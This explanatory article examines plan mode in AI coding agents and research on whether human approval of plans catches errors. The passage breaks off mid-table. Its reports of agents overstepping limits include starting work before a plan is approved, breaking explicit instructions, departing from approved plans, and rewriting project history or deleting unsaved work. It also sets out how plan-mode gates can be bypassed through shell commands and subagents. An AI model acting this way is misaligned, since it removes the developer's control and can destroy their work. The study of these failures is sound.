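# Plans and other agent-written artifacts as a review checkpoint: does human approval catch errors in AI-generated software?

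## What does a coding agent show a person before and after it writes code?

A coding agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with tools to read code, edit files and run commands over many steps. A person describes a change in ordinary English and the agent makes it. Many coding agents can first write an implementation plan, which sets out what they intend to change and how, and wait for a person to approve it before editing any code. Some also return diagrams, screenshots or recordings of what they built. Anything an agent produces for a person to inspect is called an artifact.

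The pause for approval gives the person a chance to catch a mistake early. Whether people do catch mistakes at this point is harder to establish, partly because a plan can have several effects. Writing it may help the agent produce better code even if nobody reads it. A person who does read it may better understand what the agent intends to do, or may only feel more confident. Approval also has little value unless the agent follows the plan.

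### How a software change normally travels

Software consists of text files, often thousands of them, and all the files for one product make up its codebase. A change usually starts with a ticket, which is a written request such as a bug report or an item on a team's to-do list. A careful ticket includes acceptance criteria, the conditions, ideally testable, that the finished software must meet. A programmer then edits the files, and a standard tool compares the old and new versions to produce a diff, a line-by-line list of the changes. The programmer submits the diff with a short explanation as a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main codebase. In code review, a colleague reads the pull request, asks questions and either approves it or sends it back. After approval, the change merges into the main codebase and eventually reaches users.

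A coding agent can take over the middle of this process and produce a large diff in minutes. The reviewer then has a lot of unfamiliar code to read, and if the agent misunderstood the ticket, most of that code is wasted. Written plans are meant to address this problem. *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code, contrasts them with older practice, in which engineers kept the approach in their heads and reviewers first saw it in a finished diff, when rework was already slow.

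### One request, from ticket to walkthrough

Suppose an insurance company's customers keep phoning to ask about their claims. A manager writes a ticket asking for a way for customers to check a claim's status on the company's website. An engineer pastes the ticket into a coding agent in plan mode, a setting in which the agent may explore the code and write a plan but should not change the project until a person approves.

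The agent first finds and reads the website's pages, the service that supplies claims data, the code that checks who has logged in, and the existing tests, which are small programs that run the software and check the result. If the ticket leaves something open, the agent may ask the engineer about it. Then it writes the plan.

Anthropic gives a sample plan for such a feature, which takes under a minute to read. It lists one file for the new status panel, one for the part of the server that will answer status requests, and one for tests. The order of work is the server, then the panel, then the link in the site's menu. Under "Risks", the plan lists the central claims system's limit of 50 requests a second, which means the panel must keep a temporary copy of the answers. Under "Proof", it lists tests for the four states a claim can be in and a screenshot to compare with the approved design.

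Now suppose that customers at this company can also withdraw a claim, so there is a fifth state that the agent missed. The engineer points this out in a comment or edits the plan directly, and the agent revises it. The correction takes one sentence, whereas fixing the same omission in finished code could mean changing the server, the panel and the tests. Anthropic advises engineers to also ask, before they approve the plan, what the change could break, which step carries the most risk and which alternatives Claude did not choose. It also advises them to keep revising until an engineer who never saw the conversation could build the feature from the plan alone.

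The engineer then approves the plan. The agent writes the code, runs the tests, fixes what fails and sends back a walkthrough. This is a report of what it built and how it checked it, perhaps with a picture of the new panel. The diff still has to go into a pull request. Anthropic recommends saving the approved plan with the code so that a later reviewer can compare the two, and updating the plan whenever the implementation departs from it.

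### What holds the agent back until approval

To edit a file or run a command, a language model writes a request to use a tool, and the program around the model carries it out. A plan mode can therefore hold back edits in two ways. The program can refuse every request to edit. Or it can leave the editing tools on and instruct the model not to use them, which works only as long as the model follows the instruction.

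Accounts of Claude Code differ on how much its plan mode relies on instructions and how much on tool restrictions. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined its implementation in December 2025 and found mostly instructions. Entering plan mode inserted a fairly short prompt, with wording such as "you MUST NOT make any edits", and Claude Code repeated reminders during the session. The plan was an ordinary text file in one of Claude's own folders. Ronacher had expected the tools to become read-only, but the editing tool was still available, and the agent seemed to be using it to write the plan.

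Anthropic's current documentation describes a stricter rule. It states that edits are impossible until the person approves the plan, except in interactive terminal sessions (where a person types commands into a text window) with "bypass permissions" available. That setting turns off nearly all of the tool's checks. Ronacher's account may differ because he habitually worked with all permissions granted and so saw the exception, or because Anthropic has tightened plan mode since he wrote. Anthropic's training lesson omits the exception and presents the block on edits as universal.

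Commands are a weaker point than edits. An agent explores a codebase partly through the shell, the program that passes typed commands to the operating system, and a shell command can overwrite or delete a file as easily as it can read one. What happens to these commands in Claude Code's plan mode depends on the session:

- By default, where the tool's "auto mode" is available, a separate model called the classifier reviews shell commands and blocks the ones it rejects.
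- Where auto mode is unavailable or the person has turned this review off, Claude Code asks the person about any command outside a built-in read-only set.
- In a terminal session with bypass permissions available, neither check applies to planning commands, apart from a few that still prompt.

xAI's *Plan Mode*, the guide to a similar feature in the coding tool from the company behind the Grok models, is unusually frank on this point. Until the person approves, the tool rejects every edit except edits to the plan file, even for users who have otherwise told it to approve everything. But the gate covers editing tools only, so the agent can still write to files through the shell. Nor does it cover subagents, the helper agents that the main agent can start. "Plan mode", then, promises less than a locked project. It usually guarantees that the editing tools will not run, and relies on some mixture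 of classifiers, prompts and the model's obedience for the rest.

Approving a plan also determines how much the agent may do without further review. When a plan is ready, Claude Code normally lets the user approve it and continue in auto mode, approve it but review each edit, or keep planning. In auto mode, Claude edits files in the project folder without asking. The classifier reviews most other actions and by default blocks some, such as releasing software to live systems or merging a pull request that no human has approved. It checks for actions that are dangerous or go beyond the request, so it would presumably allow a status panel that leaves out withdrawn claims. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not replace review of sensitive operations. The mode also encourages Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, so for a user who chooses it, approving the plan may be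 the last decision before the finished code arrives.

Shift+Tab normally takes a person out of plan mode, but at the approval prompt it approves the plan.

### Google Antigravity and its artifacts

Google (2025) launched Antigravity, a set of tools for directing coding agents, in November 2025, and made artifacts the main way of following an agent's work. The company's reason was practical. An agent leaves behind a log of its tool calls, one entry for every file it opened and every command it ran, and scrolling through that log is, in Google's word, "tedious". Artifacts would let a person check the agent's logic "at a glance". Simon Willison (2025), in *Google Antigravity*, an independent programmer's note on the launch, described them more plainly as Markdown documents (text files with simple formatting) that the tool creates automatically as the agent works. The range is somewhat wider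 than that:

| Item | Usual moment | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation plan | Before coding | The intended changes and the technologies the agent will use |
| Task list | Before and during coding | Concrete steps, which the agent updates as it proceeds |
| Code diff | During coding | The changed lines (Google does not strictly count it as an artifact) |
| Screenshot | Before and after a change | The state of the screen at one moment |
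| Browser recording | After coding | The agent operating the finished application |
| Walkthrough | After coding | A summary of the changes and of how the agent tested them |

People can comment on these artifacts much as they would on a shared document. In Google's *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, a tutorial for the version with a full code editor, the user asks for a simple to-do application, reads the plan, adds any comments and clicks "Proceed". Once the application is built, the agent opens it in a browser, tests it by adding and updating tasks, and writes a walkthrough, which may contain a screenshot or recording. The user then comments on the screenshot to ask for an orange theme instead of a blue one, and the agent makes the change and updates the walkthrough.

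Google goes further in a second tutorial, claiming that "Artifacts solve the trust gap" because a developer once had to read the code to verify a bug fix, whereas the agent now produces an artifact "to prove it". This claim is too strong. A recording of a working button is evidence only that the button worked on that occasion, under conditions the agent selected. We would need experiments to learn whether such recordings help reviewers judge the rest of the software.

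Whether the agent waits for a person to review its plan also depends on the settings. Google's *Agent Modes / Settings*, an earlier page of the product's documentation, listed three options for reviewing artifacts. Under "Request Review" the agent always waited for review. Under "Always Proceed" it continued immediately, even when it had decided that a plan deserved review. Under "Agent Decides" the agent chose when to ask for a review of its own work. Agentpedia's *Antigravity Auto Mode & Auto-Accept*, an outside guide that follows Google's changelog, says that Google renamed the setting "Plan Review Policy" in September 2026 and kept much the same choices.

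This setting is separate from the permissions that govern commands and files. Agentpedia reports that every permission preset in the main Antigravity application already lets the agent write files inside the project, so the plan review may be the only stop before editing begins. In the command-line version, a switch for skipping permission prompts also approved the implementation plan until an update fixed this. Before then, someone who used the switch to avoid prompts for routine commands could have skipped the plan review unintentionally.

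The agent may also write no plan for a person to review. Google now says the agent creates an implementation plan when the user types "/plan", although the tutorial for the code editor shows one appearing after an ordinary request. The older documentation also described a "Planning" mode, whose name misled at least one person. In *Planning-Mode outbreak*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user complained that the agent had twice begun to implement a plan while the user was still refining it. Another participant replied that "Planning" meant more thinking, and that users had to tell the agent separately to make no changes. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the behavior is consistent with Google's definition, under which an agent in that mode "can plan before executing tasks".

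### Other tools and staged documents

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has separate controls for planning and permissions. *Slash commands in Codex CLI* lists a "/plan" command, which asks for a proposal before implementation, and a "/permissions" command with a "Read Only" preset. OpenAI recommended that preset in its spring 2026 documentation for people who want to plan without any changes.

An early 2026 version of the instructions behind the "/plan" command is public. OpenAI's *plan prompt (#9975)*, a revision to the text that Codex gives its model, forbids edits to the project's files but allows reading, searching and running tests, even tests that leave temporary files behind. If the user asks for the work itself while plan mode is on, the model should treat the message as a request to plan that work. The plan must be "decision complete", meaning that whoever carries it out should have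 nothing left to decide. It must include exact file paths, the names of functions to add or change, test cases, and acceptance criteria tied to something a person can observe.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, follows a similar but less formal sequence. The agent asks clarifying questions, researches the codebase and writes a plan, which the user can edit as a text file before clicking to build. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the editor automatically suggests planning when a request contains words typical of complex tasks. Users can also add or remove individual to-do items in the plan, which lets them narrow the job without rewriting the request.

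Two other products split the plan into stages. GitHub's Spec Kit, released in September 2025, has the agent write a specification of what the software should do, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks. The person can correct each document before asking for the next. Amazon's Kiro, a code editor released in July 2025, uses a similar series of requirements, design and tasks, and its requirements document includes acceptance criteria. Amazon describes a shorter process for Kiro's command-line tool, in which a planning agent asks multiple-choice questions, studies the code and writes a single step-by-step plan.

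With the staged approach, a manager who cannot judge a database design can still notice that the requirements leave out withdrawn claims. But the approach also produces more pages, which a busy reader may skim.

### What real plans contain

Most plans never become public. Claude Code saves them in its own folder, and Cursor saves them by default in the user's home directory, outside the project. A few developers do commit plans to open-source repositories (a repository is a codebase stored with its history). In May 2026, Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues searched 36,710 GitHub repositories for text files in the folders where Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Gemini tools might keep plans (*An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, 2026). They found 85 plans in 10 repositories, with 72 in Cursor folders, 13 in Claude folders and none in Gemini folders.

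The researchers then sorted the sections of each plan by content. Sections on implementation steps were the most common, appearing in 54 of the 85 files. Sections on the files and locations to change appeared in 46, testing and validation in 40, and architecture and design in 26. More than half of the plans therefore had no separate section on how to check the result, although this count could easily miss tests mentioned within a list of steps. Abubakar and colleagues suggest that a plan without steps, locations or tests probably gives the agent too little guidance. Many of the plans would not meet that standard, and more would fall short of OpenAI's stricter requirement for exact names and observable criteria.

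The plans ranged from 116 to 5,227 words, with an average of 876. At 240 words a minute, the average plan takes a little under four minutes to read and the longest more than twenty. Checking a plan's description of the code against the code itself takes additional time.

These numbers come from a small, lopsided sample. One repository, a set of Salesforce extensions for a popular code editor, supplied 66 of the 85 files, and a single developer contributed 64 of those. Without that repository, implementation steps were still the most common kind of section, but only 19 plans remained and the order of the other categories changed. Developers who publish their plans may also write them more carefully than those who don't. The files also don't show which parts a person or an AI wrote. Only 27 had an explicit sign of AI co-authorship in the project history, and nothing recorded whether a person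 had corrected a plan before saving it or whether the agent had followed it. The study therefore gives a fair idea of what such plans contain, but no evidence on whether reading them helped.

### Artifacts before the work and after it

A coding agent writes an implementation plan before it writes the code, so a reader who spots a mistake in the plan can correct it before it reaches the code. At that stage, as Anthropic puts it, changing course is "still a matter of editing a document". Walkthroughs, screenshots and recordings come after the agent has done the work. They can reveal an error, but somebody must then repair or discard the code. The diff also comes after the coding, although reviewing it can still keep a bad change from reaching users.

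The later artifacts have an advantage over a plan because they can show a result. A plan states what the agent intends to do, and the agent may misread the code when writing the plan or depart from it afterwards. A screenshot at least shows software that ran, but the agent chooses what to capture. A screenshot of the insurance company's new panel with an open claim on it would look the same whether or not the code could handle a withdrawn claim.

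## Which errors could a reader find in a plan?

There are three arguments for approving a plan before coding, each only partly true: a plan is shorter than the code, it describes the agent's intent in ordinary language, and a mistake is easier to undo before the agent has built on it.

The average plan that Abubakar and colleagues collected takes about four minutes to read. Code takes much longer. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, Michael Fagan's 1976 account of formal reviews at IBM, gave a pace of about 150 lines an hour for operating-system code and about 540 for a business application. At those rates, a 1,000-line diff takes about two to seven hours. But a plan is short because it leaves out decisions that the agent makes while writing the code, after the reader has approved the plan.

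People who can't read code can help review a plan written in ordinary language, but even a clear plan can depend on facts it doesn't mention. For *WAYPOINT* (2026), Felder, Cena and Chen interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans their agents wrote. One described a plan that proposed a new dependency (outside software for the code to rely on) but overlooked a network restriction that made the dependency impossible to use. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's wiki. Another knew of constraints that existed only "in someone's head".

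### Does a late correction cost more?

Programmers have long believed that errors cost more to fix the later they are found. Fagan put the cost of late rework at 10 to 100 times that of early rework, and others have put it higher. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the belief through the literature in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* Nearly every citation led back to Barry Boehm's 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, or to related work. The textbook drew on large systems from the 1970s, and the original data points were no longer available to check.

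They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their time in minutes and the stage at which each defect entered and left the software. The median requirements defect took 13 minutes to fix in a requirements review, 10 in tests of single components, 33 when the team combined the components and 24 in tests of the whole system. A design defect took 11 minutes in a design review and 13 in system tests. Almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was defects from project planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in an early review and 24 in component tests.

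This is good evidence against a universal law of rising costs, which is all that Menzies and colleagues claim, but weaker evidence against plan approval. All 171 teams followed the same disciplined process, with reviews at many stages, and the data stop before delivery to users. The logs also list individual defects, and about a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, so the data are poorly suited to detecting cases where a team builds a whole feature that nobody wanted.

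Coding agents also change the cost of rework. Fagan came to software from hardware, where an error in silicon meant scrapping the parts. An agent's code is far cheaper to scrap. In an experiment that Felder and colleagues ran after their interviews, agents working from ordinary plans implemented a feature in an average of 15 minutes, at an average cost of $3.29. The person's time probably costs more, because somebody has to find the mistake, explain it and read a second diff.

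In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how an agent's success depends on when it receives missing information. They removed a piece of information from a task and supplied it 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the way through. On tasks that involved calling various software tools, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded was 40 percent when the agent never learned a missing goal. The chance rose to 78 percent when the agent learned the goal a tenth of the way in, almost as high as when it knew the goal from the start. It was only 44 percent when the agent learned the goal halfway through, and after that point the information no longer helped.

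The decline was less steep in code repair, where supplying a missing constraint early raised success from 56 to 81 percent, and supplying it 90 percent of the way through still raised it to 68 percent. The experiment included only 18 code tasks, and its models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the latest. It also did not test the option of discarding the work and restarting the agent. Early correction seems to be worth more, especially when the agent has the wrong goal, but these results don't suggest a hundredfold saving.

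### Four kinds of error

The insurance company's claims panel could go wrong in several ways, and they differ in how much a plan would reveal.

| Kind of error | Example | What a reader can see in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood request | The manager wants a page for customers, but the agent sets out to build a search page for call-center staff | Usually the whole error |
| False premise | The agent believes that the central claims system updates at once, when it updates overnight | The error, if the plan states the belief and the reader knows better |
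| Omission | The agent forgets that customers can withdraw a claim | Nothing, unless the reader remembers withdrawn claims |
| Coding error | The code mixes up two customers' temporary data, so that one sees the other's claim | Usually nothing, because the plan is sound |

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how often such errors occur. The researchers collected 20,574 logged sessions and used a language model to pick out 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. The agent had misread the request in 27 percent of these episodes, misread the code or the technical situation in 12 percent, and written faulty code in 18 percent. The labels overlap, and omissions had no separate label.

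A plan should help most with misunderstood requests. In one example from Tang and colleagues, the developer wanted pagination, but the agent took the request to mean infinite scrolling. The developer would probably have caught this in a plan with the line "load more items as the user scrolls". In 44 percent of the misread requests, the developer had left a consequential gap and the agent had filled it with a plausible guess. A plan can reveal that guess if the agent includes it.

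False premises are harder for a reader to spot, because a plan based on one can look normal. In 41 percent of the episodes with a wrong diagnosis, the agent had acted before it gathered enough information about the project. For example, some agents blamed stale temporary files for a build failure that one particular file had caused. Someone who knew the build well might object to a plan that began by clearing the temporary files, but a newcomer would have little reason to. The practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed found it especially hard to judge a plan in unfamiliar code. Unfamiliar code was also one of their reasons for asking for a plan.

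Omissions are harder still to find, and they are common. Fagan reported that most of the logic errors inspectors found in one program's design were things missing rather than things wrong. He gave inspectors checklists with questions such as whether the design handled every default value, because in his experience people needed prompting to find errors. A plan reader usually has no checklist and must rely on memory and imagination, which can be enough. In the experiment by Felder and colleagues, one developer read a plan for a trash folder and asked for a 30-day limit with a display of the days remaining.

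Sometimes nobody knows yet which requirements are missing. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between clients and freelance programmers for requirements missing from the first request. On average, 69 percent of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. Some of the rest may have come up only once the client had something to look at, although the timing of messages doesn't show when coding began.

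A reader can't find most coding errors in a plan. Tang and colleagues probably underestimate the share of coding errors, since developers often fix small faults without complaining to the agent. A plan can help indirectly by listing the tests the agent will run. A plan detailed enough to reveal some coding errors would no longer be short.

The most common complaint in those sessions, found in 38 percent of episodes, was that the agent had broken an explicit instruction. This can happen with any of the four kinds. One developer asked for a minimal database change, to allow blanks in a single column, and got a full migration procedure. A plan might have shown the larger change in advance, but an agent that ignores an instruction while it works may also ignore the approved plan.

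### What missing information costs an agent

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, measured how much agents lose when a request leaves things out, and how much a user's answers restore. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues from 12 Python projects, with tests to check each fix. They had GPT-4o rewrite every issue as a vague summary, without details such as code snippets and error messages. Agents then attempted the issues under three conditions:

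- **Full:** the agent received the original issue and the developers' discussion of it.
- **Hidden:** the agent received only the summary and could not ask questions.
- **Interaction:** the agent received the summary and had to question a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the full issue and a list of the files that needed changes.

The six models were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, Qwen 3 Coder, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3.1 70B. All six solved more issues with answers than without them, by as much as 74 percent in relative terms, but none matched its performance on the original issues. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest, at 89 percent of that performance. The two Claude 3.5 models reached up to 80 percent, DeepSeek-V2 59 percent and Llama 54 percent.

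The agents almost never asked questions unless the researchers required them to. In a separate test, the researchers mixed vague and complete issues and let the agents decide whether to ask. Claude Sonnet 4 told the two apart 89 percent of the time when the prompt strongly encouraged questions, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked any. An agent that doesn't ask has to guess, and without a plan the user may not learn of the guess until the code is finished.

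Ambig-SWE did not test plan review, however, and its results are closer to a best case. An agent's question tells the user what information is missing, but someone reading a plan has to notice that without help. The simulated user also had the complete answer and was always willing to give it. The summaries were vaguer than most real reports, so the experiment probably overstates how much information an ordinary ticket lacks.

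The models are also old. Li and colleagues tested newer ones in October 2026 on 100 tasks based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent chose how long to question a simulated client, then built the software with no further help. The researchers also used the same conversation to quiz the agent on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 87.5 percent on the quiz, but its software passed every test on only 67 of the 100 tasks. The scores aren't directly comparable, because a single failed test fails the whole task. Still, many errors seem to occur after an agent has understood the request, and someone reading the plan would probably miss many of them.

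### What reviewers caught before AI

Engineers reviewed one another's designs long before agents wrote any. NASA still requires project managers to hold peer reviews or inspections of software requirements, plans, and code.

Fagan's procedure was demanding. About four people, including the designer, the programmer who would write the code and a tester, first studied the design separately. They then met under a trained moderator for no more than two hours at a time. One person, usually the programmer, explained in his own words how he would implement the design, covering every branch of the logic, while the others looked for errors. The moderator recorded the errors but did not let the team work on solutions. Afterwards the moderator checked that the designer had resolved every error, and if more than 5 percent of the material had changed, the team inspected all of it again.

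Inspections of the design and code together found 82 percent of all the errors discovered in one program at the insurer Aetna by the end of six months' use. In a systems-programming project, such inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development. Design inspections alone must have found a smaller share, since both figures include errors found by inspecting the code.

Controlled experiments gave more modest results. In one, participants tried Fagan's method and two others on programs with known errors, and found no more than half of the errors with any method. Another experiment varied the number of people reading each piece of code and found no significant effect on the detection rate. Of the defects found in an industrial study of 50 design inspections, only about 5 percent first emerged in the meeting, and individuals had found the rest by reading alone. This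 is mildly encouraging for plan approval, which normally has one reader and no meeting.

Two other differences make the comparison with design inspections less encouraging. At Fagan's rates, inspecting and correcting the design for a thousand lines of operating-system code took about 100 person-hours. An agent can write a plan in minutes, and a developer may see several in a day, so developers won't inspect each one that thoroughly. Human designers also have to work through a problem to write about it, and they often leave a blank or a vague passage where their thinking is incomplete. A language model can cover the same gap with a fluent sentence. Felder and colleagues concluded from their interviews that a polished plan can hide uncertainty about its premises.

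An agent may rewrite the whole plan in response to one comment, while human designers usually change the passage that reviewers marked. The reader then has to work out what else the agent changed. But agents can produce new versions with little effort, so a reader can ask for an alternative design without taking up a week of a colleague's time.

### How many errors could approval avert?

An error that shows in a plan can still end up in the software. For plan approval to avert it, four things must happen, and each has its own rate:

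- *v* is the share of errors that are visible in the plan.
- *d* is the share of visible errors that the reader detects.
- *r* is the share of detected errors that the revision fixes.
- *c* is the share of fixed errors that stay fixed because the agent complies with the revised plan.

Each rate applies only to the errors left over from the step before, so the rates multiply:

share of errors averted = *v* × *d* × *r* × *c*

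Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent would make 100 errors over a series of tasks, and 40 of them show in its plans (*v* = 0.40). The reader notices 20 of those (*d* = 0.50), revision fixes 18 of the 20 (*r* = 0.90), and the agent carries 85 percent of the fixes into the code (*c* = 0.85). Approval then averts about 15 of the 100 errors. If the reader noticed all 40 visible errors, approval would avert about 31. It could avert at most 40, even if revision fixed every visible error and every fix reached the code.

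More detailed plans raise that ceiling but may not avert more errors. If a longer plan showed 60 of the 100 errors but its length cut the reader's detection rate to 30 percent, approval would avert about 14, slightly fewer than before. Putting the doubtful points where the reader will see them could help more than simply making the plan longer.

The real values are uncertain, but some evidence suggests that *r* and *c* can be fairly high. In the experiment by Felder and colleagues, reviewers made 137 separate comments and requests, and only two asked for something that the accepted plan then lacked, though a plan can incorporate a comment and still be wrong. Agents carried out 42 of the 51 requests that the researchers could trace into the code. If those figures are typical, most of the loss occurs at the first two steps. *d* must be lower when people skim, as several of the interviewed practitioners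 admitted doing.

The rates also differ by kind of error. For misunderstood requests, *v* might be 0.9, and for coding errors it might be close to zero, so a single average can be misleading. The formula also leaves out mistakes that a reviewer adds to a sound plan. Tests or code review would have caught some of the errors that approval prevents. Catching those early saves rework but doesn't improve the final software.

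### When does the reading pay for itself?

Suppose that reviewing a plan takes ten minutes and that a serious error takes an hour to fix if it gets through. Review then saves at least as much time as it takes if it prevents that rework at least one time in six. Ten minutes is a reasonable guess, because participants in the experiment by Felder and colleagues spent an average of 8.2 minutes on review and revision, including the agent's time, with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex.

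The chain makes one in six harder to reach than it sounds. With the invented rates above, approval averts about 15 percent of errors. Even if every plan led to exactly one error that wasted an hour, review would take ten minutes and save an average of just over nine.

Review is more worthwhile for misunderstood requests, which are easier to see in a plan and can waste the most work. With *v* at 0.9 and the other rates unchanged, approval averts about 34 percent of them, and a ten-minute review saves more time than it takes if more than about half of all plans contain one. A two-minute look to check that the agent has understood the job would need only about one plan in ten to contain one, assuming that the reader still noticed half of the visible misunderstandings. That favors a quick look at most plans and the full ten minutes for vague tickets and large changes. But if an agent can redo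 the work with twenty minutes of a person's time, a ten-minute review has to avert that rework in half of cases to break even.

Time is a fair measure of the harm from most of these errors. In 90.5 percent of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the damage was limited to the developer's effort and trust. The agent did harm that was hard to reverse in only 11 episodes, which included cases where it rewrote the project's history or deleted work that the developer had not yet saved to it. For a change that could erase customers' claims, a much smaller chance of catching an error would justify the ten minutes.

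## Does a plan change the agent's code when nobody reviews it?

If a software team turns on plan approval and its agents start to write better code, the improvement may come entirely from the agents settling on an approach before they edit anything, rather than from people approving the plans.

An experiment would need three conditions to separate the effect of the agent's planning from the effect of human approval. In a hypothetical example, an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks when it starts coding at once, 56 when it first writes a plan that nobody reads, and 58 when a person reviews the plan. Planning then adds six completed tasks, and approval adds two more. A team that left out the unread plan would see only the total gain of eight and might credit all of it to the reviewers.

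Even with three conditions, the results could be misread. Writing a plan takes extra computation, which might help the agent even if it were spent on something else. A reviewer may also tell the agent facts that could have gone into the ticket, and some of the gain attributed to review would then come from better instructions.

Abubakar and colleagues, who collected the 85 published plans, call the effect of plan files on outcomes "the most pressing open question". They propose comparing code changes with and without a saved plan in the Salesforce repository that supplied most of their sample, measuring how quickly the changes merge and how often developers later undo them. The comparison would use real work, but a saved plan doesn't show whether anyone read it, so the results couldn't separate the effect of planning from the effect of approval. Developers may also save plans mainly for harder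 changes, and the proposed controls for author and size would only partly correct for that.

Research on planning before coding is older than plan mode. In 2024 Jiang and colleagues published Self-Planning, a method in which a language model lists the steps of a solution before writing the code. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that later methods split problems into modules or generated several candidate solutions. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how planning then grew from a preliminary step into a way to control agents, for example by limiting their actions or dividing work among several of them.

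### When the agent writes its own plan

In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compared working without a plan to working from a plan that nobody read, using SWE-bench Verified, the 500 Python issues that Ambig-SWE also started from. The model either began fixing the issue immediately or first wrote a short repair plan, without changing any code, and then followed it. As an initial check, they ran two open models, each in both Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. The table shows the share of issues that each combination resolved.

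| Model | Coding agent | No plan | Own plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | Claude Code | 46.0% | 48.4% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | OpenCode | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | Claude Code | 50.8% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | OpenCode | 26.2% | 28.0% |

Each gain is 9 to 12 issues out of 500. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in any one row, although all four rows showed a gain. Both models are small by current standards. A stronger model might gain less, because it already plans as it reasons, or more, because it writes better plans.

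The quality of a plan may matter more than whether the agent has one. Thangarajah and colleagues also had stronger models, such as Claude Opus 4.5, write plans for a weaker model to carry out, and concluded that plan quality has a large effect on the result.

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger planner at the point where plan mode would normally stop for a person's approval. The system blocks the agent's first attempt to edit the source code. A separate model then reads the task and the record of the agent's work so far, and writes one plan that gives the likely cause of the bug, the code to change and the reason for the repair. The agent continues with this plan in its conversation.

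In 500 recorded runs, the agents that tried to edit source code did so at a median of 60 percent of the way through, after a lot of reading and testing, so the planner had plenty of evidence to use. Patel and colleagues found that pausing earlier gave the planner too little evidence, and that by the time of a later pause the agent had already built on its own changes.

When Qwen3-coder did the work and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the plan, pausing for the plan improved issue resolution on SWE-bench Verified by 16.8 percent in one agent program and 14.8 percent in another. On a benchmark covering nine programming languages, the improvement was 14.7 percent. Much of this presumably reflects GPT-5.6 Sol's greater ability, since the weaker model gets a stronger model's diagnosis through the plan. But a team that plans with a strong model and codes with a cheaper one might see a similar gain without anyone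 reading the plans.

### Do agents follow the plan?

An agent can write or receive a good plan and then ignore it. Plan compliance is how closely an agent's actions and code match the plan it was given. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) was the first large study of plan compliance. It examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source program that turns a language model into a coding agent.

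The plan in this study was part of SWE-agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every task. Its four phases are to navigate the codebase to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch with further tests. Liu and colleagues ran four models (GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small) with this standard plan and with seven alternatives, one of which was no plan.

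The runs covered 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified and 31 from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set that the models are less likely to have seen in training. The total of 21,120 runs matches ten runs per model on each of the 528 issues, three with the standard plan and one with each alternative.

To score compliance, a program assigned each of the agent's actions to a phase. For example, reading files counted as navigation, and writing a new test before any edit counted as reproduction. Two of the researchers labeled 320 actions by hand, and their labels almost always matched the program's. Liu and colleagues then calculated three measures for each run, each with a maximum of 1. For a plan with *m* phases:

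- **Coverage** is the number of planned phases that appear at least once, divided by *m*.
- **Order** is the largest number of planned phases whose first appearances follow the planned sequence, divided by *m*.
- **Fidelity** is *m* divided by the number of planned phases plus the number of unplanned kinds of phase that appear.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the three:

plan compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

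In one run, the agent wrote a test to reproduce the bug at step 1 and did not look through the codebase until step 5. It patched the code at step 8 and validated the patch at step 10. All four phases occurred, so coverage is 1. Navigation, patching and validation followed the planned sequence, but reproduction came too early, so order is 3/4. If the agent did nothing outside the plan, fidelity is 1 and the overall score is ∛(1 × 0.75 × 1), or about 0.91.

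Skipping a phase lowers the score more than misplacing one, because it reduces both coverage and order. An agent that navigates, patches and then stops scores 0.5 on each, and about 0.63 overall even with perfect fidelity. Agents also lose fidelity for useful work that is not in the plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small did so because they often ran the project's existing tests.

The score also doesn't measure the content of each phase. An agent could read the wrong file, write a test for the wrong bug, patch the wrong function and still score 1.

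### Good plans, poor plans and reminders

All four models resolved fewer issues when Liu and colleagues removed the plan. The drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, probably because they worked through much the same phases without being told to. It was larger for the two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest drop even though it had followed the plan least closely, so a plan can apparently help an agent that follows it only partly.

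| Change to the standard plan | Effect on the number of issues resolved |
|---|---|
| No plan | Fell for all four models, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Fell for all four, most for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Validation removed | Fell sharply for GPT-5 mini and slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
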